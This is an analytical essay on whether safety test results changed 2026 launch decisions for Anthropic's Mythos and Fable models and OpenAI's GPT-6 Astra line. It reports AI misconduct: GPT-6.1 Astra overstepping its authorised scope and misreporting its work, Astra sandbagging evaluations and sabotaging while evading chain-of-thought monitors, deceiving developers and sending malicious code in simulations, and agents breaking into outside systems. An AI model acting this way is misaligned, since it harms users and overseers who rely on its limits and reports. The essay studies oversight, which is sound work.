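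A published hacking threshold wouldn't necessarily have made the launch stricter. Nolan notes that in February OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high capability" in cybersecurity under its own framework and released the model.

In April, Anthropic said that before releasing later models of this class, it would need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on a less risky Opus model, but did not specify how well they had to work.

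### Was Anthropic short of computing capacity?

OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, was one early source for this explanation. Three days after the announcement, Adepu reported in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had told investors the delay was due to limited computing power. OpenAI had an obvious interest in investors believing this, and no direct knowledge of Anthropic's decision.

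About a week later the Financial Times gave a similar explanation, citing anonymous sources. Their account is strong evidence if they saw Anthropic's planning. But they may have been investors repeating what OpenAI had told them, in which case it adds very little. Outsiders can't tell which, so the two reports may not be independent.

The leaked draft is better evidence than either, because Anthropic wrote it before anyone had accused it of anything. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes the company calling the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promising to make it "much more efficient before any general release". The Information reports that Anthropic's annualized sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and that its service became less reliable because its servers couldn't keep up.

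The shortage was real, and Anthropic had linked the model's cost to the timing of a general release. But the same draft gave the hacking risk as the reason for starting with defenders. The April announcement repeated that reason and gave the model's price, but left out the point about efficiency. That omission is a fair reason to suspect that the public explanation was incomplete.

Anthropic may also have made its release plan more restrictive after the draft. It had intended to expand access gradually through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. By April 7 it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". New hacking results or the prospect of a cheaper successor could explain the change.

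Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the decision in October in a reply to a critic on X. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he listed it among nine decisions that had cost the company commercially, and said Anthropic held the models back until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were in place. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

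Amodei is in a good position to know why Anthropic acted, but he was defending the company's reputation when he gave his account six months later. The size of the sacrifice he describes also depends on whether Anthropic could have served the model to everyone in April, which is disputed. If it couldn't have, it gave up much less by withholding the model.

### Publicity and commercial advantage

Calling a model too dangerous to release is excellent advertising. Stratechery, a business newsletter, expresses sympathy for people who dismiss Anthropic's warnings as marketing, but accepts that this cautious rollout may have been justified. It argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their safety reasons, and that those reasons keep turning out to be good for business.

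Restricting a model can help a business in several ways. When only vetted partners have access, rivals have a harder time training cheaper models on its outputs. Early access is also a valuable favor to large customers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public later in the year, and The Decoder expected those plans to affect when they released their strongest models.

Some outsiders were suspicious, but the software developer Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, found the security risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

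Whether Anthropic's leaders were sincere doesn't settle whether the findings mattered, so it is more useful to ask what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Who gets the model first | When everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous hacking ability | Organizations that can fix important software, for that purpose only | When safeguards can block hacking |
| Too little capacity | Whoever pays most, or a limited number of customers for any purpose | When the model is cheaper to run or there are more servers |
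| Publicity | Famous names | When the publicity has done its work |
| Commercial advantage | Big customers, but not competitors | When a wider launch earns more |

### Who got the model, and for what

Anthropic's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations also received access. The choice of well-known partners is consistent with every explanation in the table. Google's inclusion is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic wanted to keep the model from competitors, since Google builds rival models, although it also sells access to Anthropic's.

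The terms of use, which let partners use Mythos only for cybersecurity, are better evidence of why Anthropic withheld it. A server shortage doesn't explain that restriction, because an hour of computing costs the same whether a customer uses it for security or for building an app. A wish for quick revenue doesn't explain it either, since The Information credits Anthropic's sales growth to its coding tools, and Anthropic was keeping its best coding model from most of the people who would have paid for it.

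Anthropic also promised partners up to $100 million in free usage. That would buy about 800 billion output tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) at the later list price of $125 per million. A company that cared only about saving capacity probably wouldn't give so much away, though one that wanted publicity or future customers might.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 partner organizations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The choice of partners seems to reflect concern about hacking, but it doesn't explain why the list had 200 names instead of 2,000. Capacity may well have limited the number.

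### What changed in June

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. If Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, Fable 5 should be worse at hacking or have better safeguards.

The Decoder reports that the model underlying Fable 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview. But Fable 5 had new safeguards, classifiers that sent hacking requests and most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic found that Fable 5 made no progress on its hacking tests with the classifiers on, although those tests didn't include attempts to get around the safeguards. In a separate program, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward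 one in a short test.

This fits the condition Anthropic had set in April. But the price fell at the same time, from $25 to $10 per million input tokens and from $125 to $50 per million output tokens. A company can cut a price without its costs falling, but a 60% cut suggests that the model had become cheaper to run, in line with the promise in the leaked draft. We would expect a release around then under either the safety or the capacity explanation, so the release doesn't show which is right.

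It is also unclear how the safeguards became ready so quickly. In late May, according to 9to5Mac (2026), Anthropic said it was making swift progress on them. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had robust enough safeguards yet. A week later it announced that its safeguards were ready.

A skeptic could conclude that something else set the launch date. A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and settled for strong ones. It admitted that Fable 5's classifiers would catch harmless requests, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends this choice, arguing that without Fable, users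 would have had the weaker Opus, not an unrestricted Mythos. Even if the charitable explanation is right, "ready" was a judgment that other pressures could have affected.

The way Anthropic rationed Fable 5 is more helpful. The company was still short of capacity in June, so it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then planned to charge for each use until, as Quartz (2026) puts it, supply caught up with demand. But anybody could buy access through the API. Anthropic could have tried the same thing in April, selling Mythos Preview to everyone at the higher price and capping how much each customer used. It chose to vet customers instead, which suggests that capacity wasn't the whole reason. (Its servers may have been under more strain in April, and each request probably cost more, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

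### The restricted twin

The best evidence is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on the same day as Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model and cost the same, but Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards on Mythos 5 and released it only to vetted partners.

A difference in serving cost can't explain this difference in access, which also continued beyond one launch. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same split between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed prices of $8 and $40, less than a third of Mythos Preview's, but the model was still available only to vetted organizations.

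Suppose an observer began with a 50% chance that hacking danger was a real reason for the April restriction. The chance that Anthropic would later keep an unguarded version from the public might be 95% if it was a real reason and 15% if it wasn't. Learning about Mythos 5 would raise the observer's estimate to 86%.

The estimate is 15% rather than zero because Anthropic had other reasons to be consistent. It would have looked foolish selling a model without safeguards in June after saying publicly in April that such a model was too dangerous to release. It also planned to consult US officials on widening access to Mythos 5. After the government forced Anthropic to suspend both models in June, the company needed government approval to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations.

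Mythos 5 shows that Anthropic would restrict a model because of its hacking ability even when it could afford to serve it, but not that Anthropic could have afforded to serve Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

### How much did the findings matter?

The findings almost certainly contributed to the decision, with an estimated probability of about 95%. In a draft it hadn't yet published, Anthropic gave hacking as a reason for withholding the model. It also let partners use the model only for security work, and kept restricting the version without safeguards after the price had fallen. Publicity and commercial advantage may have made withholding the model more attractive, but neither explains the restrictions on use very well.

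Whether the findings were necessary depends on the part of the launch. They were very probably necessary for its form, which limited the model to vetted defenders doing security work. A probability of about 90% seems right, because it is hard to see why Anthropic would have built that program around a model no better at hacking than Opus 4.6.

The findings were much less clearly necessary for keeping the model from the public in April. If the model had been just as expensive and the servers just as overloaded, but the hacking results unremarkable, Anthropic might have sold it through the API at a high price, or it might have waited for a cheaper version, as the draft suggested. If there was a 35% chance that it would have waited anyway, and a 95% chance that the findings contributed, the chance that they were necessary is about 62%. These inputs are judgments, and someone who trusts the anonymous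 sources more could reasonably end up below 50%.

The hacking results were probably enough on their own to keep the model from general release, and the capacity shortage may have been too. Internal documents from March could make this clearer, especially a forecast of how many customers the servers could support or a price list for a general launch.

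## Did testing change the OpenAI and Anthropic launches of August to November 2026?

Four months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview over its hacking ability, OpenAI slowed down a model for a similar reason. By the end of November OpenAI had also canceled a launch, and Anthropic had announced several delays. Both companies cited safety each time, but they relied on different kinds of evidence:

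| Announced (2026) | Decision | Evidence the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI slows work on GPT-6 Astra and later restricts its hacking skills | Dangerous capability evaluations |
| September 28 | OpenAI cancels the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Propensity evaluations |
| November 30 | Anthropic pauses the general release of new frontier models | A finding that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough |
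| November 30 | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | No particular test result |

### What OpenAI found in August

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) describes a very quick response. The company had evaluated Astra over the previous few days, and the night before the post it concluded from the results and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity. It then began pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and expanded its testing of the safeguards.

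A pause within about a day of a bad result is strong evidence that the result caused it. Slower pressures, such as OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public, would rarely produce a pause on that particular day. The dates come from OpenAI, but inventing them would have been risky when so many employees knew when the work had stopped. (OpenAI didn't mind the attention. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company gave it the news first.)

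Later tests strengthened the case. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that escaped a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

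OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and launched Astra two days later. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, users could use it for defensive work such as checking code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits. OpenAI planned to give trusted users more advanced functions later.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

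Finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help is one way for a model to reach Critical under OpenAI's framework. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had published this rule more than a year before it tested Astra, and obeying it was costly, so it meets two of the main conditions for a convincing threshold. What OpenAI did matches the rule only partly:

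| What the framework required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Paused work that fell short of the new controls, but continued smaller-scale work |
| Protect a Critical model during development | Encrypted saved copies, isolated test environments, monitored every use of tools and added alignment tests that could block internal use |
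| Release the model only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | Announced on September 1 that they did |

OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on August 28, four days before it publicly confirmed the Critical rating. The duty to halt arguably never fully applied, because in early August OpenAI had only failed to rule out a Critical rating, and its safeguards were in place by the time it confirmed one. That is a fair reading of the rule, but it allows a company to avoid a complete halt by confirming the rating only after its safeguards are in place.

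The standard for the safeguards was even looser. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, when it was holding Astra back and already knew what the model could do. OpenAI did publish how often Astra refused cyber jailbreaks, but readers can't tell what refusal rate would have been too low for a launch.

OpenAI launched Astra even though its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, was harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI relies partly on this monitoring to catch unauthorized behavior. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring,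 and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is a sensible reason to discount the result, but it still concerned one of the safeguards the release depended on.

### Which parts of the Astra launch did the results change?

If Astra had been no better at hacking than Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, it would still have come with refusals and classifiers, because OpenAI had strengthened its hacking safeguards with every launch since February. The Critical results can only explain what OpenAI added beyond the safeguards that weaker model would have had.

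OpenAI probably would not have tightened its limits on offensive hacking without the tests (estimated probability about 85%). It restricted the same skill that had caused alarm in testing, and planned to give a small group of testers access to that skill first. Few other explanations would lead us to expect both decisions.

The chance that Astra's hacking scores were necessary for the monitoring of its tool use is closer to 50%, because the Hugging Face break-in might have led to this monitoring even if the scores had been ordinary. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it first imposed strict controls on training and evaluations after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and determined "soon after" that Astra might be Critical. It later based the monitoring for customers on the system it used internally.

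OpenAI never said when it had planned to release Astra. The hacking results could have delayed the launch by at most 27 days, the time between the August 7 announcement and the launch. But the two-week pause in training after the break-in may have caused part of any delay, since it also covered some of Astra's training. It seems about 75% likely that the results delayed the launch, though perhaps only by a week or two. The limited access on launch day doesn't change this estimate, because OpenAI attributed it to a shortage of computing capacity.

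OpenAI might also have slowed down partly to keep its staff, a motive that had little to do with hacking. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. The test results would still have mattered if they were part of what worried those researchers.

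### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI expected to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the launch. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, explains that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorized, and the other measured whether it correctly reported what it had done.

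Both were propensity evaluations, so the cancellation doesn't show that a dangerous capability test stopped a launch. Only 25 days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest hacking rating in the company's framework. Treating the two models differently makes some sense, because a company can block users from asking for an exploit, but it is harder to protect users from a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

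This case is stronger than most because OpenAI already had a launch plan. Observers know roughly when it meant to launch the model, in which products, and when the plan changed. The case is weaker in one respect, because the plan became widely known only through reports of its cancellation. However, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* had already mentioned that GPT-6.1 existed.

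OpenAI had also said beforehand that results of this kind could have consequences. The Astra card, published on September 3, described new alignment evaluations that could block a model from internal use. This did not commit OpenAI to cancelling a public launch, and deception still had no High or Critical threshold. But OpenAI would find it awkward to sell the public a model that it had kept from its own staff because of a bad alignment result.

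The press coverage provides less evidence than the number of articles suggests. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the *New York Times* rather than the *Journal* for the news that the model fell short of OpenAI's safety standards, but both newspapers may have relied on OpenAI for the reason behind the reported cancellation.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

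OpenAI held DevDay, its annual developer event, on September 29, the day after the news. A company trying to impress developers would normally bring its best new model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thought the timing would hurt OpenAI and noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic.

Jackson also expected people to call the cancellation a trick to excite investors, but pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI's leaders would have known this, so admitting that their newest model was deceptive would have been a strange way to try to raise the company's value.

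The event may still explain when the news came out. If developers were expecting a new model on Tuesday, OpenAI had a good reason to explain its absence on Monday. It also had something else to offer, since on the day of the event it added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

That product suggests a commercial reason for the cancellation. Customers who leave an agent running all day don't want it to exceed its permissions and give a false account of what it did. OpenAI might therefore have decided that GPT-6.1 was a bad product as well as an unsafe one. The safety explanation could still be true, because the same two test results would have revealed both problems.

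Other possible reasons have less support. The model could have been a disappointment, although Gangwar reports that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI might also have lacked the computing capacity to serve it, since it had stopped selling its most expensive subscription for that reason earlier in September, but it launched two other models late that month.

### What the cancellation cost

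According to Jackson, OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1's base model and build later versions on it while fixing the problems. *GPT-6 Astra the system card* puts the training time for most of GPT-6.1 at about a week. OpenAI was therefore giving up one version that it could soon replace.

SecureBio was already testing the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on October 26, four weeks after the cancellation, and OpenAI launched it on November 17. If GPT-6.1 would have come out in October, customers waited between 17 and 47 extra days for a better Astra. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay of that size because of a model's bad behavior, but much weaker evidence that it would give up a model it couldn't replace for a year.

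GPT-6.2's scores on the two evaluations GPT-6.1 did badly on would be a good check of OpenAI's explanation. If the new model did clearly better, OpenAI probably had a real standard and waited until a model met it. If it did no better, something other than the standard must have changed between September and November. SecureBio's report can't settle this because it covers biology.

A skeptic could also point out that OpenAI kept selling the older model, GPT-6 Astra, after the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations. The institute published its findings on the day of the cancellation news. In the simulations, Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It invented identities to deceive software developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The institute noted that Astra often seemed to know it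 was in a simulation, but still found the behavior concerning.

This suggests that a bad propensity result has much less influence once a model is on the market. It doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere about GPT-6.1, because withdrawing a product that customers already use is much harder than not releasing one they have never seen, and OpenAI's own tests of Astra had gone well.

There is about an 85% chance that GPT-6.1 would have launched in October if it had done well on the two tests. Most of the remaining doubt is because OpenAI may have had other reasons not to launch that it didn't mention, such as computing capacity or a wish to go straight to GPT-6.2.

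### Anthropic's announcement covered three delays

On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on slowing down AI development. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release while Anthropic improved its safeguards. That combines separate decisions. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, both tie the six weeks to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. The passages that Johnson quotes from the essay also describe a pause in launches and a delay in internal use. Anthropic had therefore done three things:

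- It postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It said it would wait longer if necessary.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei didn't say how long this would take.
- It limited staff use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

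Testing probably didn't directly cause the pretraining delay. Amodei said no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Test results may have made the company's leaders more worried over the year, which would be conceptual use. But there is only about a 15% chance that any particular result was necessary for the delay.

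The limit on staff use is harder to classify. If Anthropic would have lifted it as soon as the tests were finished, whatever the results, then the delay depended only on running the tests.

The pause in launches is the best evidence that testing changed something. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found its classifiers "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and that it was "pushing back some model launches" as a result. By this account, Anthropic tested its safeguards and held launches unless they passed. It did much the same earlier in the year, when it kept Mythos-class models from general release until it had stronger protections against hacking.

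But outsiders can check very little of this. Amodei didn't name the models, and Ortutay, Lotz and Johnson don't give an earlier launch date for them. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic held back a model due in early December or one that wouldn't have been ready until spring. The standard for the classifiers is just as unclear.

No clear written promise forced Anthropic to act either, because in February it had dropped its pledge to pause. Its voluntary delay in November is a point in its favor, since some critics had doubted that it would ever pause. But with no published rule, Anthropic could choose both the standard and the length of the pause.

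There is about a 70% chance that the finding about the classifiers changed a launch date. The estimate is lower than for GPT-6.1 mainly because Anthropic's launch plan, unlike OpenAI's, isn't known.

### What else could have slowed Anthropic down?

Anthropic had sold shares to the public on November 19, eleven days before the essay. Around the same time, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company. A visible delay was an obvious way to answer these critics.

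Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The company's leaders couldn't have known how the market would react, so the rise doesn't show that they delayed the models to please investors. Two months earlier, Jackson had seen signs that investors disliked news of this kind.

Nolan also mentions rumors that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. The rumors spread over the weekend of November 28, too late to explain the delay in pretraining. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Axios about apparently the same delay for its November 24 story on employees' fears over unreleased models. A real discovery could have come before the rumors, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed one, and some experts thought the claims were overblown.

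A change of policy is a better explanation for the pretraining delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued in September that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. A delay in November looks like the company acting on that view. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, many of them from the teams that train its models, and was moving more than 100 others. A company interested only in publicity wouldn't need to go that far. (Losing those people may also have slowed the training.)

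Amodei called the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would delay dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the true figure was probably a little higher. The two claims are compatible. A model that starts training six weeks late may well launch about six weeks late, but Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and later models can catch up. The pause in launches probably hurts the company more, because it can't sell a model it hasn't released.

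### Evaluators inside the company

Some outsiders may be able to check Anthropic's account. In September the company committed to hosting embedded evaluators, people from other organizations who assess its safety practices from inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that this work has begun and now wants a law requiring every frontier developer to host such evaluators. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the first groups, with "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models.

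An embedded evaluator could establish several things that the essay leaves out, if the company's arrangements allowed it to see the relevant files:

- the launch dates on the schedule before the classifier tests
- the standard that the classifiers had to meet, and when Anthropic set it
- the test results, and when the company's leaders received them
- whether Anthropic ends the pause when the classifiers meet that standard, or at some other time

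The last item may be the most useful because it hasn't happened yet. The safeguard explanation becomes more likely if the classifiers pass in January and the models launch soon afterwards, and much less likely if the models launch right after a rival's release while the classifiers are still failing.

Access to models doesn't necessarily give evaluators access to launch meetings, though. An evaluator who attacks classifiers every day may learn exactly how weak they are without learning why the company postponed a launch. Evaluators who arrived in the autumn may also never have seen the earlier plans.

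### Would the tests have mattered without the summer's incidents?

All these decisions came after the Hugging Face break-in and after Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests in which somebody had accidentally given them an internet connection. The US government was also putting pressure on both companies. It had forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June and had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol. By August, Axios reports, both companies faced a voluntary federal review of their models.

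It is tempting to treat the incidents as the real cause and the tests as an excuse. One reason to doubt this is that the two companies reacted differently at first. Just before OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both companies had experienced incidents and both faced the same government, so those pressures weren't always enough to cause a pause. OpenAI had Astra's hacking results as well. (Its incident was also more serious, so this comparison can't separate the two causes completely.)

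The incidents could also have made the tests more influential. In the earlier invented example, a bad result raises the chance that a model is dangerous to 29.6%. A developer that would gain 400 from launching and lose 1,000 in a disaster launches anyway, because the expected loss is only 296. Suppose a public break-in then convinces its leaders that they would lose 2,000 in a disaster. The expected loss after a bad result is now 592, so they hold the model. Without a test they would still launch, because a 5% chance of losing 2,000 is an expected loss of only 100.

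The break-in also gave OpenAI new tests, including the bait test and the blocking alignment evaluations. An observer therefore can't simply imagine September without the break-in and leave OpenAI's tests unchanged. The fairest version of the question is whether each company would have made the same decision if it had received a similar result in a calmer year:

| Decision | Chance that the result was necessary, given the pressures | Chance that a similar result would have been enough without them |
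|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on hacking with GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 75% |
| Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra's October launch | 85% | 45% |
| Pausing Anthropic's launches | 70% | 55% |

These figures are judgments, and those in the last column are rougher. The hacking limits depended least on the incidents because OpenAI's framework already required extra protection for a Critical model before 2026. OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra's offensive skills even if its agents had never attacked anyone.

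GPT-6.1 is the opposite case. It exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done, much like the behavior that had been embarrassing OpenAI for months, and no published threshold covered these failings. In a calmer year, OpenAI might have fixed what it could, described the rest in a system card and launched the model in October. The test results did change the 2026 launch, but perhaps only because leaders had just seen what such behavior could lead to.

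Anthropic falls somewhere in between. In April, before the government suspended Fable 5, the company said it wanted better safeguards before releasing models as capable as Mythos, so it already cared about its classifiers. But after June, if it launched a model with weak classifiers, officials might also take the model off the market again. That risk gave Anthropic a commercial reason to take a bad safeguard result seriously.
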